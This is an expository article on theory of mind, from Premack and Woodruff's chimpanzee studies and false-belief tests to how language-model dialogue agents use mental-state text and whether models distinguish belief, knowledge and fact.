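# Theory of mind in language model agents and its use in social dialogue

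## What "theory of mind" means

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to oneself and others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there, though neither the desire nor the belief is visible. Researchers studying apes introduced the term, and child psychologists soon adopted it. In computer science, some developers now also use it for making conversational programs write out what each party believes, wants or feels before every turn.

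Theory of mind is also called "mindreading", "folk psychology" or "mentalising", terms that mean essentially the same thing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997). "Mentalising" is the most convenient word for the activity itself, which is representing someone's mental states and using that representation, rather than producing the right words by some other means.

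### The chimpanzee question

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. By their definition, an individual has one if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them lets an individual predict what others will do. They deliberately did not require the chimpanzee's attributions to be complete, or even accurate.

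The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with years of laboratory training. She watched short films of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that, for example, hung too high or lay too far outside the bars. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each film, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. Sarah picked the solution 21 times out of 24. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

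Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah saw someone who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also took two alternatives seriously. Sarah might have met enough similar situations to complete a familiar sequence without thinking about anyone's mind. Or she might have put herself in the man's place and picked what she would do. To test the second alternative, they made new films with two actors, a trainer she was fond of and an acquaintance she was not, and offered her photographs of successes and of failures or mishaps. She chose the success eight times out of eight for the trainer and twice out of eight for the acquaintance. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, which they should not have if she was only imagining herself in the cage.

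That does not show that Sarah attributed beliefs to anyone. A test aimed more directly at knowledge had an adult and a four-year-old girl attempt the same tasks, but it was uninformative because Sarah mostly chose the correct outcome for both. Premack and Woodruff admitted that they had run only a few of the experiments their thesis needed. Later research indicates that apes have some understanding of what others want and know, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but whether they understand false beliefs remains doubtful.

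### The false-belief test

Several commentators on the 1978 paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a better test would need to involve a mistaken belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) retraces the reasoning. If an observer knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees someone looking for food, the observer can predict that the person will go to the basket simply because the chocolate is there. The person's belief adds nothing to the prediction, since it matches the facts. Predictions based on the facts and predictions based on the person's belief differ only when the person is mistaken.

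Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this idea in 1983, and two years later Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the version that became standard. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look? A child who answers from Sally's point of view says the basket, because she left the chocolate there and has no reason to think it has moved. Four-year-olds tend to give this answer, while younger children tend to say the box, where the chocolate actually is. Children everywhere make this change, typically in the preschool years, though somewhat earlier in some places than others.

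Passing the false-belief test is supposed to show that a child can attribute a false belief, and so understands that people act on what they believe. Bloom and German accept that logic but doubt the test is a good measure of theory of mind. To pass, a child also has to follow two characters, remember two hiding places and realise that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task in which an out-of-date photograph replaces the belief, so their difficulty may not be with understanding minds. Children too young to pass the test still adjust to what other people know. Two-year-olds who want a toy from a high shelf are more likely to name it and point to it if their parent was absent when it was put there.

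Bloom and German conclude that we learn much when a subject passes the false-belief task, but not necessarily when it fails. That seems right for a toddler or a chimpanzee, but it is much less safe to assume for a computer program that has processed many retellings of the Sally and Anne story.

Attributions can also nest, as in one of Premack and Woodruff's examples, "Mary knows that John thinks he will win." They thought about four such layers were enough to make people uncomfortable. In the classic test for children, John and Mary each learn separately that an ice-cream van has left the park, but John does not know that Mary has heard. Children are asked where John thinks Mary will go for her ice cream. To answer correctly that he thinks she will go to the park, a child must represent John's mistaken belief about Mary's belief. Children pass this test about two years later than the simpler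 one.

The nested mistake can also be about something other than a belief, such as a feeling. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions about conversations, includes cases where Bob thinks that Alice feels relieved when she actually feels frustrated. In conversation, misreading someone in this way is probably more common than being mistaken about a moved object, like the chocolate.

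Researchers number the layers of mental states differently. Shinoda and colleagues call what Alice feels a first-order state and what Bob thinks she feels a second-order state. Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, call an agent's view of its partner's mental state a "first-order belief", though it would be second-order in Shinoda and colleagues' numbering. It is therefore safer to specify whose mental state is meant than to rely on the number.

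### Two accounts of how people do it

The theory-theory is one account of how people work out what others think. It holds that they rely on tacit knowledge of how minds work. For example, they might tacitly know that if someone wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about, then other things being equal they will decide on that action. Some theory-theorists hold that children build up this knowledge by testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, while others hold that a good part of it is innate.

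According to simulation theory, people need little of that knowledge. To guess a chess opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's aims and beliefs, decides what to play, and attributes that decision to the opponent. If people work this way, they should often assume that others think what they themselves would have thought.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave, calculating from aerodynamic theory or building a model and testing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers now think that people do some of both. It also notes that the theory-theory became so popular that the capacity was named after it. The term "theory of mind" can therefore sound like a commitment to that account, but most current writers use it without that commitment.

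### Same answers, same computation

Psychologists could agree that people attribute mental states without settling how they do it. That question is harder to postpone with machines. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that much of the disagreement about language models (the programs behind chatbots) comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether the model attributes the same mental state that a person would, given the same observed action. The second is whether it gets from the action to the mental state by the same computation.

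Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with multiplication. Someone who asks whether a language model has learned to multiply might mean only that it outputs the same product as people do when given X and Y, or might mean that it has learned the procedure people use. A lookup table of stored answers would meet the first standard but ordinarily not the second, although Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use lookup tables too. Most adults, for example, remember seven times eight rather than working it out. The difference matters in practice because a table that stops at twelve times twelve can't answer thirteen times fourteen, and a test that used only numbers up to twelve wouldn't reveal this.

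Their other example is a robot whose only rule is to raise an arm to its forehead when it sees a red dot. It passes a well-known test of self-recognition when put in front of a mirror with a dot on its head. The engineer has found another way to pass, so the result doesn't show that the robot recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

Hu and colleagues distinguish three increasingly strict senses in which a model might "have" theory of mind. In the first, the model gives the same answers as people. In the second, it also uses the same computations to reach them. In the third, those computations must also be theory-like, meaning that they start from a model of how mental states cause actions and use it to infer mental states from actions. The third sense is so strict that people would not meet it if simulation theory fully explained how they understand other minds.

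A model's computation is hard to observe, but its answers to a well-chosen set of questions can provide evidence about it. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a character in a room with a closed box nearby and a covered basket about fifty steps away. It varies what the character wants, what the character believes is in each container, and the effort of getting there, and checks whether GPT-4o's predictions combine these factors as a formal model of human reasoning does. The evidence is still a set of answers, but a pattern across many related cases is harder to produce from stored replies than one correct answer about Sally.

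### How a language model plays a part

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. The text it starts from is called the prompt. A user's question is a prompt, and so is the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

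A social dialogue agent is a model prompted to play one character in a conversation, with a private goal to pursue. In one of Hwang and colleagues' scenarios, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to keep and the other wants to share. The prompt gives the model the scene, a name and one friend's goal, and the model writes that friend's lines. A second model, or a second copy of the same one, plays the other friend. A line like "I'm freezing" describes the character rather than the model.

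Developers can also ask a model to write out step-by-step reasoning, often called chain of thought, before it answers. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but this doesn't mean that the reasoning produced it. In the camping scene, the reasoning might read, "She is cold and uncomfortable, so a compromise could appeal to her." Shinoda and colleagues have each model put such thoughts in brackets, and their software deletes the bracketed text before the other model receives the line. Mental-state text is text about mental states that a model writes before its utterance and that its conversation partner does not see.

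Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Developers continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples until similar text becomes more probable. Hwang and colleagues chose their examples from simulated conversations that had gone well for the two sides taken together.

Another language model usually judges how well an agent did in a conversation. It reads the whole conversation and scores it, for instance from 0 to 10 for how far a character achieved its goal. Hwang and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to evaluate their finished agents, and found that its goal scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.13 across three runs. This is good evidence that the judge is consistent, but it doesn't show whether people would give the same scores.

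### A capacity, a score and a step in a program

Papers on agents use "theory of mind" for three different things, sometimes within a few pages. Often they mean a capacity. Hwang and colleagues introduce it as the ability to understand the mental states of others, and cite Premack and Woodruff. Premack and Woodruff's 1978 definition also covers one's own mental states, which is relevant because agents often write about the character they are playing as well as about the other party.

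Sometimes the term means a test score. Shinoda and colleagues report "ToM performance" as the percentage of multiple-choice questions that a model gets right. On their simplest questions about belief, people scored 87.5 per cent and a crude baseline that relied on overlapping words scored 40.8 per cent. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent. A system can therefore score well above chance without attributing mental states, and the multiplication example leaves open what a higher score reflects.

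Theory of mind can also be a component of a program. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers expect that a system with some form of theory of mind will better predict how people react, and adapt to them. What the component does varies considerably. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), a "ToM module" predicts the partner's next action and passes the prediction to a second module, which chooses what to do. The ToM module can simulate an agent that is itself predicting another agent, but it passes on only an action, without a belief or desire. The agents in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which have roles such as managing food or medical supplies, fill in a section headed "Beliefs on Others" with the plans and actions they expect from their fellow agents. Hwang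 and colleagues' agent comes closest to the psychologists' usage, because it writes about beliefs, desires, emotions and the like before it speaks.

A finding about the component can be mistaken for a finding about the capacity. Hwang and colleagues write that models "that explicitly use ToM get better at dialogue". In their simplest comparison, the same untrained model either does or does not write a passage about mental states before each utterance. A program can include that step whether or not its model has the capacity, and people understand one another without writing anything down.

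## Where the list of five mental states comes from

Shinoda and colleagues' test questions and Hwang and colleagues' agent deal with the same five kinds of mental state: belief, desire, intention, emotion and knowledge. Other papers on language models use the same five or a similar list. The list comes from an inventory of tests for children under six, which AI researchers later shortened for practical reasons, not because psychologists had found that the mind has five kinds of state.

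### An inventory of children's tests

Psychologists have published many tests of young children's theory of mind, often as small variations on one another. *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin et al., 2020) catalogues these tests to help researchers and clinicians choose one. It covers 830 studies, which used 220 distinct measures, and sorts the measures by what they test into seven categories: emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or hears), knowledge, beliefs, and "mentalistic understanding of non-literal communication", which includes sarcasm, jokes, lies and social gaffes. The categories contain 39 narrower abilities.

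They write that they sorted the measures mainly to organise a large amount of data. They also hoped that other researchers would adopt the category names, since existing theories gave few details of what theory of mind consists of. But the categories reflect what psychologists had chosen to test, which was mostly beliefs, and the share of studies in each category doesn't measure how often young children think about that mental state. Beliefs featured in 75.5 per cent of the studies, emotions in 23.9, desires in 21.4, knowledge in 19.6, percepts in 11.7, intentions in 4.3 and non-literal communication in 3.6. Some studies are counted in more than one category.

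Some tests could have gone under several headings. In one, a character is happy to see a can of a favourite drink, unaware that it now contains a drink the character dislikes. The child must infer the character's feeling from both the belief and the preference. Beaudoin and colleagues filed this test under beliefs and say they made such choices for practical reasons.

They also acknowledge that they chose which tests to include based on their definition of theory of mind, which is forming a representation of one's own or others' mental states. They left out tests of empathy, a well-known task that involves reading feelings from people's eyes, and measures of how many mental-state words a child uses. The last exclusion is awkward for anyone applying the categories to agents, because an agent's mental-state text consists of such words.

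### From children to language models

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, brought the seven categories into research on language models. They thought that existing tests of machines covered too few mental states and often didn't make clear which ones they were testing. They chose this scheme because it came from a broad review, and because tests for small children have simple set-ups that are easier to give to a language model. These are good reasons for a test designer, but they don't show that the mind itself is divided into these seven categories, and Ma and colleagues accept that the definition of theory of mind is still disputed.

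Beaudoin and colleagues called the seven categories "mental states and social situations", whereas Ma and colleagues call them all "mental states". The newer label doesn't fit sarcasm, which isn't a mental state, although people need to attribute mental states to understand it. Ma and colleagues also reviewed 21 tests of machines and found that researchers had concentrated on belief and intention, whereas research on children had hardly covered intention.

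*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the seven categories to six by dropping percepts, which require visual cues. It consists of 2,860 multiple-choice questions about short everyday stories. It kept non-literal communication, which 748 of the questions test. In one story a cook adds too much salt and someone mocks him, and the model has to explain the remark.

Shinoda and colleagues reduced the list to five. They dropped percepts and non-literal communication because these categories "require a multimodal context and/or pose challenges in verbalization". That is, they may need pictures or sound as well as text, or may be hard to put into words. This mattered because, in their method, a model completes a sentence that begins with words such as "I want" or "I feel", and there is no obvious way to begin such a sentence for sarcasm.

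That is a fair reason for leaving the two categories out of one data set, but a weak one for leaving them out of every agent. Percepts could begin with "I see" or "I hear." A story can also state who saw what, as the story of Sally and Anne does, and ToMBench includes text-only questions about sarcasm and white lies. (Shinoda and colleagues list only the five dimensions for ToMBench in their comparison of earlier tests, omitting the category that its designers had kept.) Shinoda and colleagues cite Ma and colleagues for their choice of categories, but Ma and colleagues had called perception crucial for agents that operate in the world and communicate with people.

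Hwang and colleagues cite Shinoda and colleagues and name the same five dimensions. By this point, researchers were using headings from a catalogue of children's tests to guide what an agent writes before it speaks.

### Belief, desire and intention

Software researchers had an older, shorter list: belief, desire and intention (BDI). It has a different kind of justification, drawn from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of intention. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) turned many elements of that theory into a formal model of software agents, in which intention has equal status with belief.

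In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) justified including beliefs, desires and intentions by explaining what each does in an agent. Their main example was an air-traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, which had to estimate when aircraft would arrive, put them in order and issue instructions to pilots.

- The system can't measure the wind everywhere at once, so it has to store a picture of its surroundings and keep updating it. Rao and Georgeff call this picture its beliefs.
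- It also needs information about its objectives and how much each one matters. It might have to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting the most out of the runway, and these aims can conflict. They are its desires.
- Conditions may change while the system is calculating or acting. If it reconsidered everything at each step it would waste time, and if it never reconsidered it might persist with a plan that no longer worked. It therefore stores its chosen plan and reopens the question only when something significant has changed. The stored plan is its intention.

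This argument supports a list better than the history of the five dimensions does, because it shows what would go wrong if a designer removed an item. But Rao and Georgeff argue only that such a system needs all three, and explicitly do not claim that three are enough. Some decision theorists doubted that all three were necessary. In its section *Rao and Georgeff*, a survey of agent theories describes how Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had built a theory on beliefs and goals alone, defining intention in terms of them. The survey found no consensus among philosophers or AI researchers on which combination best characterises a rational agent.

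This scheme leaves out emotion and knowledge. An air-traffic system doesn't need to represent emotion when it reasons about the wind, which has no feelings. It also doesn't need to separate knowledge from belief, since it acts on its best estimate, which Rao and Georgeff allow may be wrong. The two friends with one blanket, however, are each dealing with someone who has feelings and who may lack information that the other has. One could therefore defend adding emotion and knowledge for social dialogue as Rao and Georgeff defended their three states, by showing what an agent would get wrong without them.

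Research on language models continues both traditions. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the seven categories to compare tests, but one of the tests it surveys, NegotiationToM, takes its categories from the belief-desire-intention scheme. That scheme has no category for emotion, though one might expect emotion to matter to the two sides in a negotiation, whom the test's questions are about.

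### How the lists differ

The list can vary even within a single paper. Hwang and colleagues say in their main text that each passage their agent writes should cover at least three of the five dimensions. The prompt that produces these passages has a looser list of "example" dimensions, with "Knowledge gaps" in place of knowledge and a final entry, "Others", for any further mental state that might help.

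The prompt explains a knowledge gap as information that the speaker lacks and may want, which is nearly the opposite of knowledge. In one of Hwang and colleagues' scenarios, a buyer hopes to pay $4,600 for a used car and doesn't know that the seller's target is only $3,260. Of the two targets, only the seller's falls under the prompt's heading, because the buyer already knows their own.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers MetaMind, a system that makes several guesses about a user's state of mind before it replies and labels them as beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions or thoughts. "Thought" is broad and could include most beliefs. Knowledge isn't on the list, yet when MetaMind's developers tested it with GPT-4 on ToMBench, the largest gain came on questions about knowledge, where accuracy rose from 52.1 to 68.2 per cent. MetaMind also has a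 memory of the user and checks its guesses against social norms, so the labels may have had little to do with the gain. Still, the result suggests that a model can get better at questions about what people know without a label for knowledge.

| List | What it has besides belief, desire and intention |
|---|---|
| Rao and Georgeff, software agents | Nothing |
| Beaudoin and colleagues, children's tests | Emotion, knowledge, percepts, non-literal communication |
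| Chen and colleagues, ToMBench | Emotion, knowledge, non-literal communication |
| Shinoda and colleagues, ToMATO | Emotion, knowledge |
| Hwang and colleagues, main text | Emotion, knowledge |
| Hwang and colleagues, prompt | Emotion, knowledge gaps, others |
| MetaMind | Emotion, thought |

Belief, desire and intention appear in every row. The disagreements are about what else to include.

### What follows if the list is a convention

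A checklist may help a model write something relevant even if its headings are conventions that don't match real divisions in the mind. But such a mismatch would limit what researchers can conclude from results sorted under those headings.

Whether a test is comprehensive depends on the list of mental states used to judge it. Shinoda and colleagues describe ToMATO as the most comprehensive test of its kind, and its questions do cover all five states, both as one character's own and as the other character's view of them. But it was not designed to test understanding of sarcasm or of what someone could see, so it is comprehensive only by a standard that leaves those out.

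Counts have a similar weakness. Hwang and colleagues sorted their agents' mental-state text into the five dimensions and found that training made a model write more about intentions and less about emotions. The direction of the change is probably real, but its size depends on how one separates the dimensions. In one sample passage, a playwright writes, "I aim to secure a fair price for the rights." That could be a desire, since she wants a fair price, or an intention, since she is planning to get it.

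The success of an agent that uses the list also doesn't show that the list is right. Testing that would require removing or replacing individual headings and seeing how the conversations change. Hwang and colleagues' main comparisons instead include or omit mental-state text as a whole, so their results don't show whether an agent needs all five headings, or whether two of them, or a plain instruction to consider the other person, would work as well.

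Theory of mind also includes understanding how mental states relate to each other and to what people see and do. Many of Beaudoin and colleagues' 39 narrower abilities concern these connections, such as that people's desires affect their emotions and actions, that someone who didn't see a thing may not know about it, or that one can predict an action from a belief. These connections make attributions useful for explaining and predicting behaviour. A prompt that names only the five dimensions leaves the model to supply the connections, so an agent could write a sensible sentence under every heading without relating any of them to what the other person is likely to do.

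### What is lost without perception and irony

People's beliefs change with what they see and hear. Liu and colleagues, who write about robots and other devices that share a space with people, give the example of a person who believes that the cup is on the table. If an agent records this belief but not what the person has seen, it can't reliably tell whether the belief should have changed when someone moved the cup.

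Some evidence suggests that models have had trouble working out which events a character is aware of. A method called SimToM has a model first pick out those events and then answer using only them. According to the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, models of the time could have nearly solved two standard tests, ToMi and BigToM, if they had done the first step perfectly. Those tests depend heavily on who witnessed what, so perception may matter less elsewhere than these results suggest.

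In a typed conversation between two characters, the loss is probably smaller because each receives every line the other says. It grows when a third person joins. In FANToM, another test that Shinoda and colleagues discuss, characters enter and leave a group conversation and so miss some of what the others say. An agent could record this under knowledge, where Beaudoin and colleagues put the link between perceiving and knowing. But Hwang and colleagues' "knowledge gaps" heading is about what the speaker is missing, so it gives the agent no particular reason to note what its partner has missed.

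Dropping non-literal communication from the list removes a reminder to ask whether speakers mean what they say. An agent can still record sarcasm without a separate heading, by writing that someone is annoyed or doesn't believe what they have just said. A capable model may not need the reminder. In tests by MetaMind's developers, GPT-4 on its own correctly answered 84 per cent of ToMBench's questions about non-literal communication. But those questions often draw attention to the odd remark by asking why someone made it, and an agent doesn't get that cue in the middle of a conversation.

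Hwang and colleagues' scenarios give characters many reasons not to say what they think. In one, a roommate worries about the taste of the other's cooking but doesn't want to hurt the cook's feelings. If the roommate says, "It looks delicious, but I've already eaten," an agent playing the cook could take this at face value and write, under belief, that the roommate thinks the food looks delicious.

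## Belief, knowledge, desire, intention and emotion told apart

An agent that writes "the roommate thinks the food looks delicious" when the roommate does not has misjudged a belief. It could also misjudge what the roommate wants, plans or feels, which would lead the cook to a different error.

The camping scenario that Hwang and colleagues use is a convenient place to compare the five states. Call the friend who wants to share the only blanket Sharon, and the one who wants to keep it Keith. Each also has private notes that the other can't see. Hers add that she is extremely cold, and his that he has a lower tolerance for cold and feels that he needs the blanket more. Some invented lines for each of them might be:

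| State | Sharon | Keith |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "I think the blanket is big enough for both of us." | "I think Sharon will be fine in her coat." |
| Knowledge | "I know we only have one blanket." | "I know I don't cope well with the cold." |
| Desire | "I want us to share the blanket." | "I want the blanket to myself." |
| Intention | "I'm going to point out that we'd both be warmer under it." | "I'm going to tell her that I need it more." |
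| Emotion | "I'm frightened of how cold it will get." | "I feel guilty about not offering it." |

### What someone takes to be true

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not it is. Keith's belief that Sharon will be fine in her coat is false, since her notes describe her as extremely cold, but it still helps explain why he hasn't offered her the blanket. The prompt that Hwang and colleagues give their agents defines beliefs as "facts the speaker accepts as true or false", which is slightly awkward because a false belief isn't a fact.

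Knowledge is stricter than belief, because people can only know things that are true. Philosophers therefore call knowledge "factive". Keith can't know that Sharon will be fine if she won't be.

A belief can be true without being knowledge. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues give the example of John, who puts a house key in his jacket pocket and doesn't notice it fall out. He has forgotten that another house key is in the other pocket. John believes that he has a house key in his pocket, and he does, but it seems wrong to say that he knows it. Philosophers have argued for decades about exactly what such a belief lacks.

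In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, Gurney and Marsella (2026) argue that to work out what someone believes, an observer has to reconstruct what that person encountered, in what order, from whom and how credible it was. They treat this as the central problem of mentalising. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". If Sam has seen only the label, she will believe the bag contains chocolate. If a friend she trusts has already told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, she will believe her friend.

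In the tent, Sharon has no particular reason to think that Keith feels the cold more than she does until he mentions it. Even then, she may not believe him, because he has an obvious motive for saying it. An agent that records only what Sharon has heard, and not whether she finds it credible, could therefore get her belief wrong.

Gurney and Marsella prefer the term "belief-like states", which leaves open whether the states they describe meet every philosophical condition for belief. Similar caution is useful with an agent, because "Keith thinks Sharon will be fine" describes the character, not the model.

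### Knowing that, knowing whether, and not knowing

A speaker who says that someone knows something is also saying that it is true. If Keith writes "Sharon knows that I need the blanket more", he accepts that he does need it more and implies that she is asking for it anyway. "Sharon believes that I need the blanket more" doesn't commit him to needing it more. "Sharon doesn't know that I need the blanket more" does, even though it is a negative sentence, and it also suggests that he could tell her.

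Knowing *whether* is different because Sharon can attribute it to Keith without knowing the answer herself. If Keith packed the car, she can think "Keith knows whether there's another blanket in the car." Phillips and colleagues call this representing "egocentric ignorance", meaning that one recognises that someone else is better informed. In their example, a person says that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper but has no idea themselves. Such attributions help in conversation by identifying whom to ask. According to the online post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 and other leading models of 2026 do noticeably worse than people at identifying who could answer a given question.

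Lacking information is also different from having a false belief. If Sharon has never wondered what is in the car, she has no belief about it, and Keith only has to tell her. If she wrongly thinks the car is empty, he has to correct her, which may need more tact.

A character has to notice a gap in her knowledge before she can write it under the "knowledge gaps" heading in Hwang and colleagues' prompt. Sharon can write "I don't know whether there's another blanket in the car" only if the possibility has occurred to her. If it hasn't, Keith may still be able to see what she is missing.

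### Does knowledge come before belief?

Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is a more basic ability than attributing belief and doesn't depend on it, although it is natural to think of knowledge as belief with something added, such as truth and good reasons. If people attributed knowledge in that second way, they would first work out what someone believes and then check whether the belief qualifies. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether attributing belief depends on attributing knowledge, since the two abilities might be independent.

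They draw on several kinds of evidence:

- Non-human primates appear to keep track of what others know, but not of what others believe.
- Children can attribute knowledge at an earlier age than they can attribute belief.
- Adults probably keep track of what others know automatically, but the same isn't true of belief.
- Adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than to make an equivalent judgement about what someone believes.
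- Some patients who have difficulty representing beliefs may still be able to represent knowledge.

The difference in speed is especially relevant to whether one ability depends on the other. If people had to decide what Keith believes before deciding what he knows, they should take longer to judge what he knows.

Phillips and colleagues also suggest that the purpose of tracking what others know is to learn about the world from them. If Sharon can tell that Keith knows where the dry firewood is, she can follow him to it. They think researchers have neglected this side of theory of mind, partly because false-belief tests are so convenient. In January 2018, they searched Google Scholar for papers on theory of mind and found 7,930 that mentioned belief tests and 897 that mentioned tests of knowledge or ignorance.

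Several commentators have replied. Westra, in *Why is knowledge faster than (true) belief?*, accepts that people attribute knowledge faster and more automatically than belief, but objects that Phillips and colleagues don't explain why. Nagel (2020), in *The distinctive character of knowledge*, points out that anyone who knows something also has a true belief about it, which can make it hard to explain why an action seems to come from one rather than the other. When Keith walks straight to the firewood, for example, he has both knowledge and a true belief about where it is. Nagel thinks a simpler account of knowledge helps solve this problem. Bender and Gatewood doubt that knowledge and belief are as separate as Phillips and colleagues assume, and think culture and language shape how they are related.

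In *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, Rakoczy and Proft (2022) answer the question in their title "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge. One relevant difference is what psychologists call aspectuality, the fact that someone can know a thing under one description but not under another. Keith may know that the man in the next tent snores without knowing that his new boss snores, even if they are the same man. A young child or an ape could notice that Keith had heard the snoring without understanding this distinction.

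This reply seems the most promising because it lets us accept the evidence about children and apes while limiting what we conclude from it. Keeping track of who has had access to which information may well come before attributing belief, but it doesn't follow that attributing knowledge in the full adult sense also comes before attributing belief.

Language models need not acquire abilities in the order that children do, so the debate doesn't settle how to build an agent. It does count against treating knowledge as a minor kind of belief, which might be one reason for leaving knowledge off a list of mental states. An agent that considers only what Keith believes, and where he might be wrong, could easily overlook that he might know something useful.

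### Whether models keep belief, knowledge and fact apart

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, thought that research on language models had concentrated on theory of mind and neglected more basic distinctions between belief, knowledge and fact. To test whether models make these distinctions, they built KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, a user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, whether or not X is true.

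Models often failed to acknowledge a speaker's stated belief when it was false. James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth instead of telling him what he believes.

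The journal version of the study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives average results for older models and for newer ones, meaning GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models. When checking facts, the newer models were 91.1 per cent accurate on true statements and 91.5 per cent accurate on false ones. But they were 34.3 per cent less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. Older models were 38.6 per cent less likely to do so.

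The results were very different when the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X". Newer models were only 1.6 per cent less accurate on false beliefs than on true ones, compared with 15.5 per cent for older models. If the newer models couldn't represent a false belief, they should have had as much trouble with Mary's as with the user's. The third-person result is also more relevant to an agent that writes "Keith thinks I'll be fine in my coat", since that sentence is about someone else's belief.

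A later study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), supports a different explanation of the first-person failures. It suggests that models confuse two tasks, checking whether X is true when users have asked only whether they themselves believe X. Nguyen and Salim gave 10 open-weight models 1,000 of KaBLE's statements, half true and half false. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions.

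The wording strongly affected the gap in accuracy between true and false statements. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate on true statements than on false ones. The gap rose to 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", it reversed, and the models were 14 points more accurate on false statements. The models would show this reversal if they were checking facts, because it is correct to doubt a false statement.

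Nguyen and Salim then had another model sort a sample of the written reasoning by strategy. In about 43 per cent of the sample, the model being tested mainly checked whether the statement was true. When the statement was false, models that reasoned this way answered correctly 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.8 per cent for those that used other strategies. This is only a correlation, and some feature of the question could have caused both the checking and the wrong answer.

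To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. For false statements with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy was 48.3 per cent without an instruction, 80.7 per cent when the models were told not to check facts, and 37.2 per cent when they were told to check them. One sentence in a prompt can't teach a model what a belief is, so much of the original failure must have been a misreading of the question. Even when told not to check facts, the models still got about a fifth of the answers wrong.

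They also intervened inside the models, reducing how much weight each model gave to the words of the statement while it produced its answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent and barely reduced its ability to say whether the statements were true. The effects in the other nine models were smaller, mixed or absent, so the evidence from this intervention is much weaker than the evidence from the instruction.

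These were all single questions, and Nguyen and Salim note that the instruction's effect might not last through a longer conversation. They also didn't test the leading closed models. For a social dialogue agent, the risk is probably greatest when the other character says something false. If Keith announces that wool blankets don't work when two people share them, a model playing Sharon might correct him immediately. It would be more useful to consider first whether he believes this or is making it up to keep the blanket.

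### Wanting and intending

Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If both lists say butter and the man comes home with margarine, the detective's mistake is in his list, but the man's is in his shopping, and he can't correct it by crossing out "butter".

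A belief, like the detective's list, is supposed to match the world, while a desire, like the shopper's list, is satisfied when the world comes to match it. If Keith thinks Sharon is warm and then sees her shivering, he should change his mind. If he wants the blanket to himself and she pulls half of it over herself, his desire is frustrated but not mistaken.

Hwang and colleagues' prompt defines desires as "outcomes or states the speaker wants to bring about". This suits an agent with a goal, but it is narrower than the ordinary idea of desire, since people also want things they can't bring about. Both campers, for example, presumably want the night to be warmer.

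Desires and intentions have the same direction of fit, because the world must change to fulfil either one. Michael Bratman, whose theory influenced the belief-desire-intention scheme, holds that an intention involves a commitment and a desire need not. A desire is one of many things that may influence what a person does, and another desire can outweigh it, whereas an intention settles what the person will do, at least for the time being.

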